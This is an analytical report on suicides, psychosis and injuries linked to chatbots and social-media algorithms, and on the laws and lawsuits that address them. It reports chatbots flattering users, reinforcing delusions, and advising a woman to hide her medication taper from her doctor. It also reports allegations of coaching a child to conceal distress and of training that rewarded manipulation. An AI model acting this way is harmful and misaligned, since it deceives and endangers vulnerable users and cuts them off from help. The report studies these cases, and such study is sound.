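The coroner, Andrew Walker, found that the platforms' algorithms had in some circumstances produced binges of such material, some of which she had not requested. Some posts romanticised self-harm, and others discouraged people from talking to anyone who might help. He concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content, and that the content had contributed "in a more than minimal way". A representative of Meta, which owns Instagram, told the inquest that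 most of the posts were safe for children, and apologised for some that broke its rules. A Pinterest executive also apologised, and accepted that the site had not been safe when she used it.

This is the only one of the six deaths in which an official has heard evidence and found that an automated system played a part. A coroner determines how someone died, not who is liable, and a contribution that is more than minimal may still be small. Walker also didn't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the posts.

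### How much of this was persuasion?

| Conduct | Example | Is it persuasion? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying information | Answering Adam Raine's questions about methods, as his parents allege | Usually not |
| Agreeing | Telling Wan she could cut her pills without her doctor | Only on broad definitions |
| Discouraging outside help | Advising Wan to hide the taper from her doctor | Yes |
| Urging | Telling Wan that she must persevere | Yes |
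| Building a false world | Convincing Gavalas of a secret mission, as his father alleges | Yes, by deception |

These verdicts concern what the system wrote and leave aside whether software can have aims. Anyone would call the same messages persuasion if a person had sent them to Wan, and she could not tell the difference as she read them.

Supplying information is the conduct least like persuasion. In 2025, three clinicians in Washington State published the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with a toxic compound for three months. He arrived at hospital paranoid, began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks. The clinicians could not see his conversation, so they put a similar question to ChatGPT. The reply included the compound and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no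 question about why they wanted to know, which they presumed a doctor would have asked. The man had already decided to change his diet, and this evidence suggests that accurate information given in the wrong context was enough to injure him.

In practice, agreement often comes with an argument. The reply about the antidepressant combined approval of Wan's suggestion with a short and rather skilful argument for it. The argument gave her a false reason to think it was safe, which was that doctors quietly allow it, and a flattering reason to think it suited her.

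When an assistant discourages outside help, it is persuading the person about something other than the dangerous act. ChatGPT could convince Wan that her doctor needn't know without convincing her that stopping her medication was wise. The advice about her doctor may have been the most damaging she got, since a doctor who knew could have argued against the rest. Someone checking each message for encouragement of self-harm could easily miss a sentence about what not to mention at an appointment.

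False beliefs can lead to harm in another way. If Gavalas believed what his father says he believed, ordinary motives such as loyalty and fear could have led him to act without further urging. Deceivers have always used false beliefs this way, but this case is unusual because, as far as anyone has shown, nobody set out to deceive him.

In other deaths, a chatbot seems to have done none of the five. A 29-year-old American woman who died by suicide in February 2025 had spent months confiding in a ChatGPT persona she used as a therapist. It told her to seek more help. Her parents discovered the conversations five months after her death. If the chats harmed her, it was by giving her somewhere to talk that alerted no one who could step in. It is equally possible that without them she would have talked to nobody.

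The families' lawyers describe ChatGPT's conduct differently. Seven suits that Tech Justice Law Project (2025) helped file in November 2025 accuse it of emotional manipulation, while a mother who sued in June 2026 blames its design (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, 2026). Lawyers choose their words to suit the claims they can bring, so neither label helps much in deciding what happened.

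### What psychiatrists have reported

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no cases at the time. By 2025 users and their relatives were writing to him to describe such cases, and he called for proper studies, because these accounts cannot establish that a chatbot caused or worsened a delusion.

In 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania. During long sessions with a chatbot, she came to believe that she could communicate through it with her dead brother. Her doctors read the logs and found that the chatbot had validated and encouraged the idea and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication. Three months later, after she had stopped taking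 it and gone back to using chatbots intensively, she became ill again.

Doctors who suspect that a drug has caused a side effect look for a relapse on renewed exposure, but her relapse is much weaker evidence because other causes were present. She was taking a prescribed stimulant before the first episode and had restarted it before the second, and she had been going without sleep before she first fell ill. Stimulants and sleep loss can each bring on psychosis without a chatbot. Pierre and colleagues concluded cautiously that new psychosis can emerge in the setting of immersive chatbot use, meaning that the two occurred together. They also noted that she had several risk factors.

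Østergaard's group later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region. They found a few dozen whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by strengthening a delusion. The records also described patients who used chatbots to learn about their illness or to feel less lonely. Neither count shows how common such cases are, because both depend on whether staff asked about chatbots and recorded the answer.

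Some people who recover from delusions can say what convinced them. Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old Canadian, is suing OpenAI over a delusional episode. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), his lawyers say ChatGPT was a useful tool for him for nearly two years, then changed without warning. According to press accounts, he came to believe that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was real, and each time it assured him that it was. He began to doubt it after he described the theory to a different chatbot, which told him it was almost certainly false.

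That second chatbot was Gemini, the same product that Gavalas's father blames for his son's death. One difference is that Brooks came to Gemini from outside, with a question, whereas Gavalas had been immersed in the story with it for some time. Brooks's experience also suggests that ChatGPT's reassurance helped sustain his belief. He was looking for evidence, took ChatGPT's agreement as evidence, and changed his mind when Gemini gave him a different answer.

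### Deaths that would have happened anyway

By the World Health Organization's estimate, about nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If a chatbot has 800 million users who die at that rate, the number of suicides among them in a year is

$$800{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{9}{100{,}000} = 72{,}000$$

That is nearly 1,400 deaths a week, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Its users aren't a random sample of people, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Still, thousands of families could find a chatbot on a dead relative's phone, and many would find conversations about despair, because people in despair talk about it. Chatbot use before a death is therefore almost no evidence that the chatbot contributed to it.

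The content and timing of the chatbot's messages are better evidence. Suppose that in one year the chatbot prevents 1,000 of those 72,000 deaths, and that 500 others occur only because of it. Suppose also that it had encouraged suicide in 80 per cent of those 500 deaths but in only 1 per cent of the rest, and that, where it had done so, the encouragement came on the person's last day in three quarters of the cases in the first group and a tenth of those in the second. All of these figures are invented.

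| | All deaths | Chatbot had encouraged suicide | It did so on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths the chatbot brought about | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| Deaths that would have happened anyway | 71,000 | 710 | 71 |
| Share the chatbot brought about | 0.7% | 36% | 81% |

If all that is known is that a user died, the estimated chance that the chatbot was responsible is below 1 per cent. Knowing that the user received an encouraging message on the last day raises the estimate to about 81 per cent. This higher figure is sensitive to its assumptions, because people often talk most on their worst day and may press a chatbot hardest then. If the encouragement fell on the last day in half of the deaths that would have happened anyway, there would be 355 such cases instead of 71, and the estimate would drop to 46 per cent.

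The case reports also leave out the people a chatbot saves. In the example, the chatbot saved 1,000 people, twice as many as it killed, but the survivors would leave no court file, and most would never know that it had saved them. The case reports would be the same if it had saved nobody, so they can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good, though a company whose product saves some people may still be to blame for the deaths of others.

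Wan's death is harder to attribute to coincidence. Roughly one in a thousand adults with epilepsy dies suddenly and without another explanation each year, so the chance in any given four weeks is about 1 in 13,000. The risk is higher for people with uncontrolled seizures, and Wan's case became known only because she died. But stopping a drug that prevents seizures is known to cause them, she reported possible seizures to ChatGPT, and the laboratory result supports the same account. It is less clear whether she would have stopped the drug without ChatGPT, because she had strong reasons of her own to want to. The schedule, the encouragement when she wavered and the advice about her doctor all suggest that ChatGPT made a difference, but there is no way to know what she would have done that January without them.

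### Prior illness and partial transcripts

Companies often point to illness that began before the person used the chatbot, as OpenAI did in Raine's case. This is a fair point about causation, because someone who has thought about suicide for years is more likely than users in general to die by suicide, whatever software he uses.

Prior illness is a stronger argument about what caused a death than about what the system should have done. A person who tells an assistant about years of suicidal thoughts is disclosing that he is in danger, which is a reason for it to respond with more care. The families don't always dispute the illness. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her and then himself, describes him as already unstable when he encountered ChatGPT "at the most dangerous possible moment", according to Fortune (2025). In seven other suits, the plaintiffs claim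 that ChatGPT drove people to suicide or delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems. If those claims hold up, prior illness can't be the whole explanation, though a lack of history doesn't rule out a first episode of psychosis, and many first episodes begin in early adulthood.

A family's lawyers can pick the twenty worst messages out of a transcript of many thousands, and a company's lawyers can count the referrals to a crisis line. Both selections may be accurate. But in both Raine's case and Wan's, the system apparently gave the same person good advice and terrible advice, so any short extract will mislead in one direction or the other. A reader needs to know whether the referrals stopped as the danger grew, what the person had just written, and what the person did next. Only the full record contains that, and the company normally holds it.

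Access to the complete logs has not settled Wan's case, but it has narrowed the public dispute. People now disagree mainly about the model's age and the cause of death, and very little about what the model wrote. Independent experts could read other complete logs in confidence, as a coroner reads medical records, so nobody would have to publish a dead person's private messages.

### Persuasion without a persuader

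The case reports point to persuasion as the mechanism more than the label "nudging" would suggest. In the conversations that outsiders have read most closely, ChatGPT gave Wan reasons, false authority, flattery and reassurance, and Brooks was looking for evidence when he accepted what it told him. But lawyers and reporters naturally quote the messages that look most like persuasion. A death like the one in the opening case would be unlikely to reach a court or a newspaper, because three weeks of quiet sympathy would make weak evidence.

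The cases come closer than the trials did to showing that harm and persuasion can occur separately. The man who replaced his table salt seems to have been injured by information alone, although nobody has his transcript. The inquest into Molly Russell's death found that material chosen by algorithms contributed to it. The algorithms presented no arguments, but some of the posts did. Her case is therefore one of serious harm without persuasion by the AI system, though the people who wrote the posts may have persuaded her.

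Different conduct needs different remedies. A rule against manipulation could cover the advice to hide the taper from Wan's doctor and the mission that Gavalas's father describes. It would not have made ChatGPT ask the man why he wanted to avoid chloride, or changed what Instagram recommended to Molly Russell. Raine, Gavalas and Wan all reportedly received referrals to help, so referrals are not enough by themselves. In Wan's case, the assistant would have had to keep saying that her doctor needed to know, even when she wanted a different answer, and refuse to write the schedule.

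## How the law separates encouragement, exploitation and speech

Legislators treated encouraging suicide as a distinct wrong long before chatbots existed. In England and Wales, the Suicide Act 1961 decriminalised attempted suicide but made it a crime to encourage or help another person to kill themselves. Few other laws make it a serious crime to urge someone to do something lawful.

### Crimes of encouragement

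Under the current version of the Act, a person commits the offence by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting suicide, with the intention that it will. Nobody has to die or attempt suicide, and the offender doesn't have to know who will read the message. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The Online Safety Act 2023 created a similar offence of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm, with a maximum sentence of five years. The injury has to amount to grievous bodily harm, though several smaller injuries can add up to that.

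The chatbot's reply to the man may well have been capable of encouraging him. But a prosecutor would need a defendant who intended it to encourage him. A model is not a person in law, and nobody at the company wanted him to die. English juries can sometimes infer intention when a defendant knew that a result was virtually certain, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can be almost sure that some of its chatbot's replies will encourage somebody. Applying that inference so broadly would make many manufacturers criminals, since a carmaker also knows that people will die in its cars.

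American prosecutors have sometimes won convictions without proving intention. In 2014 an 18-year-old in Massachusetts killed himself after his girlfriend, Michelle Carter, then 17, urged him to in text messages. The state had no law against encouraging suicide, so prosecutors charged her with involuntary manslaughter, which requires recklessness but no intention to kill. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, the trial judge convicted her because she told him to go back when he became frightened and broke off the attempt, and because she called nobody although she knew the danger he was in. He did not convict her for the earlier messages. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019 and rejected her free speech defence.

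Recklessness describes a careless company better than intention does. But Carter's guilt depended on what she knew about one person at one moment, and a company's staff usually know nothing about a conversation as it happens. The judge's reasoning would also not cover most of what the companion did, because it agreed with the man for three weeks and never told him to do anything.

*State v. Melchert-Dinkel* concerned a Minnesota nurse who posed online as a suicidal young woman and befriended people who were thinking of killing themselves. Two of them died. State law made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist a suicide. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court struck out "advise" and "encourage" because they restricted too much protected speech, including that of people who merely hold that suicide can be justified. The court upheld the ban on assisting, which it interpreted to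 cover words that enable someone to carry out a suicide, such as instructions, but not general comfort or support. A lower court then convicted him of assisting one of the suicides.

The Minnesota court protected persuasion and left help punishable, the reverse of what most people would guess. If a human had done what Adam Raine's parents accuse ChatGPT of, answering questions about methods would be closer to a crime in Minnesota than agreeing that life is hopeless. The ruling separates serious harm from persuasion very clearly, but it also leaves an AI companion's nightly sympathy lawful.

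Criminal law still matters to companies. Rinkerman (2026) describes a criminal investigation of OpenAI by Florida's attorney general. Lawyers who asked a California court to combine several civil lawsuits over ChatGPT cited the state's statutes on involuntary manslaughter and on deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging suicide.

### The European bans on manipulation and exploitation

A company can break the European Union's AI Act without intending to harm anyone. Two of the practices banned by Article 5 are relevant here, manipulation under point (a) and exploitation under point (b). Both bans have applied since February 2025, and the fine can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Point (a) has four elements:

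- Technique. The system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
- Objective or effect. The aim or the result is to distort someone's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- Decision. The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- Harm. This causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

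"Purposefully" seems to exclude the man's companion, because nobody designed it to manipulate him. But the European Commission interprets the word more broadly in its February 2025 guidelines on the bans. The guidelines cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training, for example because human raters scored them higher, even if no human intended it. Williams and colleagues' models learned to encourage drug use in a similar way. However, the guidelines also exclude lawful persuasion, meaning influence that is transparent and respects a person's autonomy, and it isn't obvious whether an agreeable reply qualifies.

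The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator need not prove what the company intended. But the regulator would still have to show that the man made a decision he would not otherwise have made. He was hopeless before he opened the app, so he might have made the same decision without it. The same doubt arises under philosophical definitions of manipulation that require the victim to have been disinclined to act.

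Point (b) covers a system that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again with the objective or effect of materially distorting their behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't require an argument, a lie, a manipulative technique or an impaired decision, which makes it the closest thing in European law to a ban on harmful nudging. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that nudges people with mental disabilities into behaviour that harms them.

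The list of vulnerabilities limits its reach. A long-standing depression might qualify as a disability, but a bad month would not. Under the guidelines, temporary unemployment can count as an economic vulnerability, but loneliness is excluded because anyone can be lonely. The man has lost his job and fallen out with his brother, so his lawyers would want to show that the companion exploited his unemployment, even though his isolation kept him talking to it.

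Significant harm includes damage to mental and physical health, and the Act's preamble mentions harms that build up over time. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts this but doubts that the ban will prevent the harm that long conversations can do. He describes a chatbot that reinforces someone's low mood over weeks, months or years through exchanges that each seem insignificant. The companion closely fits this description. No single reply impairs the man's judgment, and there may be no particular evening on which his behaviour became distorted. A regulator would need the whole record of their conversations and some idea of how he would have felt without the companion.

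Krook also argues that transparency rules, which he regards as the core of the Act, will not help much. People can grow attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is, and the man knew from the start that he was talking to software. Krook cites evidence that labelling a system as AI can deepen trust in it.

The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 left points (a) and (b) unchanged. Someone injured by a banned system can complain to a national authority, but the Act itself gives them no right to sue for damages.

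### Laws written for companion chatbots

New York and California avoid the problem of intention by telling companies what their products must do. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers AI companions that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

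California's Senate Bill 243 took effect in January 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, chatbot operators must maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content and limit the sexually explicit content that minors see. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. Unlike New York's law, California's lets an injured person sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

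A company can break either law even if it meant well and its chatbot persuaded no one. But both laws are triggered by what the user says about suicide or self-harm. The man mentioned neither, and Bowen Wan, who died after stopping her epilepsy medication, wasn't suicidal. Counting referrals is also a poor way to measure safety, since several people who reportedly received them still died.

The three-hour notices address long sessions, which seem to be a poor sign of dependence. An earlier draft of the California bill addressed compulsive use more directly. It would have barred operators from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more, but legislators removed this before passing the bill. Washington's House Bill 2225, from the 2026 session, applies the idea to minors by forbidding manipulative engagement techniques, such as discouraging a child from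 taking a break. That would cover many of the chatbot replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues collected.

Plaintiffs have begun to use the California law. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, describes a suit on behalf of a 13-year-old who allegedly exchanged thousands of messages a month with Google's Gemini on a school laptop. The lawyers allege that Gemini diagnosed her with severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. The case reached a California federal court in November 2026, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. She encountered the chatbot as a feature of Google's search engine, and nobody marketed it to her as a friend. The law defines a companion by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so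 the court may have to decide whether a search feature that a child confides in qualifies.

### Why plaintiffs plead defective design

Most families who believe a chatbot talked their son into suicide sue over how the company built it rather than what it said to him. American courts have a long record of dismissing claims that words caused a death. In 1988, for instance, a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed a rock song for their son's suicide. Character.AI relied on this record when Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued it. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes the company's motion to dismiss, which argued that courts have "consistently applied the First Amendment" to such claims, including where the speech allegedly led a minor to suicide.

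The First Amendment protects free speech with some exceptions, but none fits these cases well. Incitement, for instance, covers speech that is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action, and suicide is generally not unlawful. A plaintiff who argues that an AI system persuaded the user therefore has to prove an intention that probably didn't exist, and helps the company by describing its product as a speaker.

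Product law avoids both difficulties. The main theories in these cases are as follows, applied to the man's companion.

| Theory | What the plaintiff must show | How it might apply to the companion |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury | Training for return visits made it agree with a man in despair |
| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning, and a warning would have made a difference | Nobody told him that it agrees with everyone, though he might have carried on anyway |
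| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care and broke it | It could foresee that desperate people would use the app and did not prepare it for them |
| Deceptive trade practice | The company misled customers, who suffered for it | It presented software as a friend who understood him |

In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) allowed Garcia to proceed on all four claims. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the judge made no finding about what caused the boy's death. She held that Character.AI could invoke its users' right to receive speech, much as a court had once allowed a beer seller to defend the rights of its young customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

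The judge's reasons bear on cases where a chatbot influences someone but no person is trying to persuade them. Character.AI had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. The judge replied that games are protected because they communicate ideas, and that the company had not explained how its characters were similar. She also drew on Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubts about social media moderation. Barrett had questioned whether any human chooses to express a view when a platform's owners let a language model decide which posts are hateful. A company therefore weakens its claim to be expressing anything the more it insists that nobody meant what the chatbot wrote.

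Critics find the judge's reasoning unpersuasive. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* calls the First Amendment discussion weird and points to the words "at this stage", which postpone the question. Users' right to receive speech is also a problem for the judge's approach. A reader may learn as much from a paragraph written by a model as from one written by a person, and a government free to censor all chatbot output would have considerable power over what people read.

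Character.AI also argued that strict product liability did not apply because it provided a service. Courts don't usually treat ideas and words as products, and have refused to do so for video games and Dungeons & Dragons books. The judge treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from its design, such as the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms, but not so far as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". The judge also kept Google in the case as the alleged supplier of a component, but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

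This division is harder to maintain for a chatbot than for most products. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but everything a chatbot writes is possible only because of its design. A missing age check is separate from the words on the screen, whereas a sycophantic design is itself a tendency to write certain things. If the man's family sued over the training that made his companion agreeable, they would have to use the companion's words as evidence, and the company would argue that the suit was really about speech.

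No higher court has resolved this. The judge refused to let the defendants appeal early, the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia dropped the case that October. Other judges may consider the ruling, but it doesn't bind them.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

In February 2026 the Superior Court of California brought together twelve suits against OpenAI, including those of Adam Raine's parents and Allan Brooks, in *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs had proposed the name "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation". The court named the cases "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", although OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

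The petition alleges that several features fostered psychological dependency, including a memory that stores intimate details, mannerisms that suggest human empathy, sycophancy that mirrors and affirms the user's emotions, pressure to keep talking, and constant availability, which can displace other people. Almost all of this would also apply to an AI companion that never argued for anything.

California courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which is the standard that the Raines invoke in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). It is unclear what an ordinary consumer expects of a chatbot at two in the morning. The second test weighs the risks of the design against its benefits, considering whether a safer one was feasible. It resembles a formula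 for negligence that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a precaution is required if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm without it, and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose a check for growing despair in long conversations would cost a company 30 million dollars a year and prevent ten deaths, each valued at 10 million dollars. The burden is 30 million and the expected loss 100 million, so the company ought to add the check. But if the check also put off users whom the chatbot would have helped, and eight of them died, the burden would rise to 110 million and the company could justify leaving it out. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get, because nobody knows how many people chatbots save.

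The calculation concerns all users at once, so it doesn't require a harmful argument in any particular conversation. This suits cases where the system quietly agreed with the user. But a plaintiff must still connect the general defect to one person's injury.

It is also hard to say what the design of a language model is. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know at a precise level why a model chooses one word over another. A lawyer can't point to the line of code that made the companion agree. But plaintiffs don't have to explain each reply if they can show that a different way of training produces fewer bad ones. The sycophantic GPT-4o update had a less sycophantic alternative in the previous version, which OpenAI restored within days.

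The cases have moved slowly. The February order paused most work in them until a new judge took over, and in August that judge appointed the plaintiffs' leading lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By then, Microsoft was also a defendant. A separate federal suit over the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son will proceed alongside the state cases. OpenAI had argued that this suit duplicated a state case, but in April a judge found "doubt that resolution of the state court proceedings will resolve this matter" (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he relied on differences in the harms alleged. None of these rulings concerns whether ChatGPT was defective.

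### Meta, YouTube and the states

The design theory has already succeeded against social media companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her 3 million dollars and recommended another 3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial*). Ten of the twelve jurors consistently sided with her, and the law required nine.

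The plaintiff's lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplaying videos and notifications. The judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos the plaintiff had seen, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that another ruling in the same group of cases had rejected the companies' argument that Section 230 protected them from the claims altogether.

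The jury therefore found that a product's design had seriously harmed someone, leaving aside anything anyone had said to her. This is strong legal support for treating compulsive use as a harm that can occur without persuasion, but weaker evidence about what happened to her. Jurors ignored the content because the law required it, and no one had shown that an endless feed of dull videos would have harmed her as much. The judge has the final say on damages, and both companies said they would consider appealing.

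A chatbot company is in a different position under Section 230, since its own model writes the replies. It could still claim the defence, for instance by arguing that a reply only repackages text from other people's websites, but that argument looks weak when the model composes a personal answer to a man about his family. But it is harder for chatbot plaintiffs to ask a jury to ignore content, because they can't describe a companion as agreeable without saying what it agreed with, whereas an endless feed can be described without mentioning any post.

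State governments have sued as well. In the week of the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken state law by harming children's mental health and safety. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August 2026. Florida had sued OpenAI in June. In October, eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, with many claims similar to those Meta had settled, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

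The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they weren't. As evidence of harm, they allege that ChatGPT assisted suicide or failed to discourage it, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They cite its sycophancy and imitation of human feeling as signs that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and build dependency. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

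Consumer protection law lets the states make persuasion part of the case again, this time with an identifiable persuader. The misleading statements in these suits are OpenAI's marketing and its age rating, which people wrote and approved. A state doesn't have to settle whether a model can deceive anyone if it can prove that the company did. But the legal wrong then depends on advertising. If OpenAI had promised nothing about safety, the states' main claim would have been much weaker, even though the same conversations would have been just as dangerous.

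### Speech, causation and misuse

Of the three main defences that OpenAI and other defendants raise, free speech is the most sweeping because it could end a case before anyone looks at the evidence. It is still being contested in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where the plaintiff responded in October 2026 that OpenAI "can't hide behind the First Amendment" (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). That case concerns violence against others, but a ruling on whether a chatbot's words are protected speech would matter for suicide cases too.

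Causation is the defence that depends most on the facts. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which broke the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. Florida courts make an exception for those with custody of the person, such as a hospital. The judge in Garcia's case saw no authority for extending this exception to a company that merely controlled its app. She still found a duty, because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control when they released the app.

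The Los Angeles plaintiff only had to show that the platforms' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. Meta blamed her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube's figures showed she had watched its endless short videos for about a minute a day on average. Most jurors could still find for her, and did, because a harm can have more than one substantial factor. So an earlier illness doesn't automatically defeat a claim, though a jury may conclude from it that the chatbot added little.

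The third defence is misuse. In its reply to the Raine suit, OpenAI pointed to terms of use that forbade minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbade anyone to bypass its safeguards. Misuse generally defeats a product claim only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Teenagers ignore terms of use, and people in crisis give harmless-sounding reasons for their questions. About a month before its reply, OpenAI had published an estimate of how many users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. After that, it was hard to call such use unforeseeable, but Adam Raine had died six months before the estimate appeared.

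A company can know that some users are in danger without knowing which ones. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The argument has some force against a claim that staff should have called the police, but less against a claim about the product's design, because a product can respond to what a user writes without any employee reading the conversation.

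### What legal categories show about distinctness

Court rulings provide little evidence about how a system influences its users. Judges and juries decide who should pay, and they often set aside evidence that a psychologist would want, as the Los Angeles jury had to with the videos. No court has tested whether agreeing with someone strengthens their belief in the way an argument does.

The law supports separability more firmly. Minnesota punishes assistance but not encouragement, and a jury has held two companies liable for a design without considering any message. These are legal judgments that serious harm can occur without persuasion, not new evidence that it has. They would carry more weight if a court had reached the same conclusion about a chatbot after hearing experts from both sides.

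The difference matters greatly for remedies. A law against encouraging suicide requires intent, so it can apply to a cruel stranger online but not to the company behind the man's companion. Design rules apply to that company whether or not its chatbot persuades anyone. The two kinds of rule do overlap somewhat. The AI Act deals with manipulation and exploitation in neighbouring clauses with the same maximum fine, and consumer protection law can cover both a chatbot that claims to be human and a company that exaggerates its chatbot's safety. No law yet written would clearly have required the companion to disagree with the man.

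## How developers and official bodies classify the risk

No law clearly requires an AI companion to disagree with a user in despair, so the user's safety depends largely on what companies choose to test for, and their risk categories influence that choice. The categories show how the people who manage AI systems divide up the problem, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment because a company may also choose categories that satisfy a regulator or suit its existing teams.

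### Two sections of the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes manipulation, which they define as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. Most of their examples involve a human culprit, such as a fraudster or a propagandist.

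Bengio and colleagues class risks to human autonomy as systemic risks. They describe autonomy as having one's own values and motives and being able to act on them, which requires the ability to understand a situation and think it over. Their section on these risks covers emotional dependence, AI companions and mental health. It also covers less dramatic losses, such as doctors becoming about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours unaided in one study after several months of working with AI. The man's three weeks with his companion fit this category fairly well, since they may have left him less able to think clearly about his family, although nobody intended that.

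But the manipulation section also includes harm that nobody intended. It cites studies in which products optimised for engagement, including some AI companions, fostered dependence, reinforced harmful beliefs or encouraged dangerous actions. Both sections cover sycophancy and suicides after chatbot use. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence on deliberate manipulation is also relevant to other risks. The two headings are therefore poor evidence that there are two kinds of harm.

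The line between manipulation and legitimate influence is disputed, and Bengio and colleagues warn that measures against manipulation will probably also restrict useful educational, emotional and commercial applications. Developers could instead train models to promote users' wellbeing, but that would require weighing what people want at the moment against what they would want on reflection. For example, a user might want to keep talking to the model tonight but, on reflection, wish he had called his brother.

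### Thresholds for severe harm

Several developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out how capable a model can become before it needs extra safeguards. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this is reasonably likely to cause additional harm at severe scale. Google DeepMind (2026) connects its experiments on manipulation to this threshold.

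Google calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and classes it as misuse, meaning that someone uses the model to cause harm. Google also has a lower level for significant but less than severe harm, which covers biological and similar weapons and models that might escape human control, but not manipulation.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers must always assess. The definition covers strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The man's case falls outside this definition because he was one private individual and nobody had a strategy to manipulate him.

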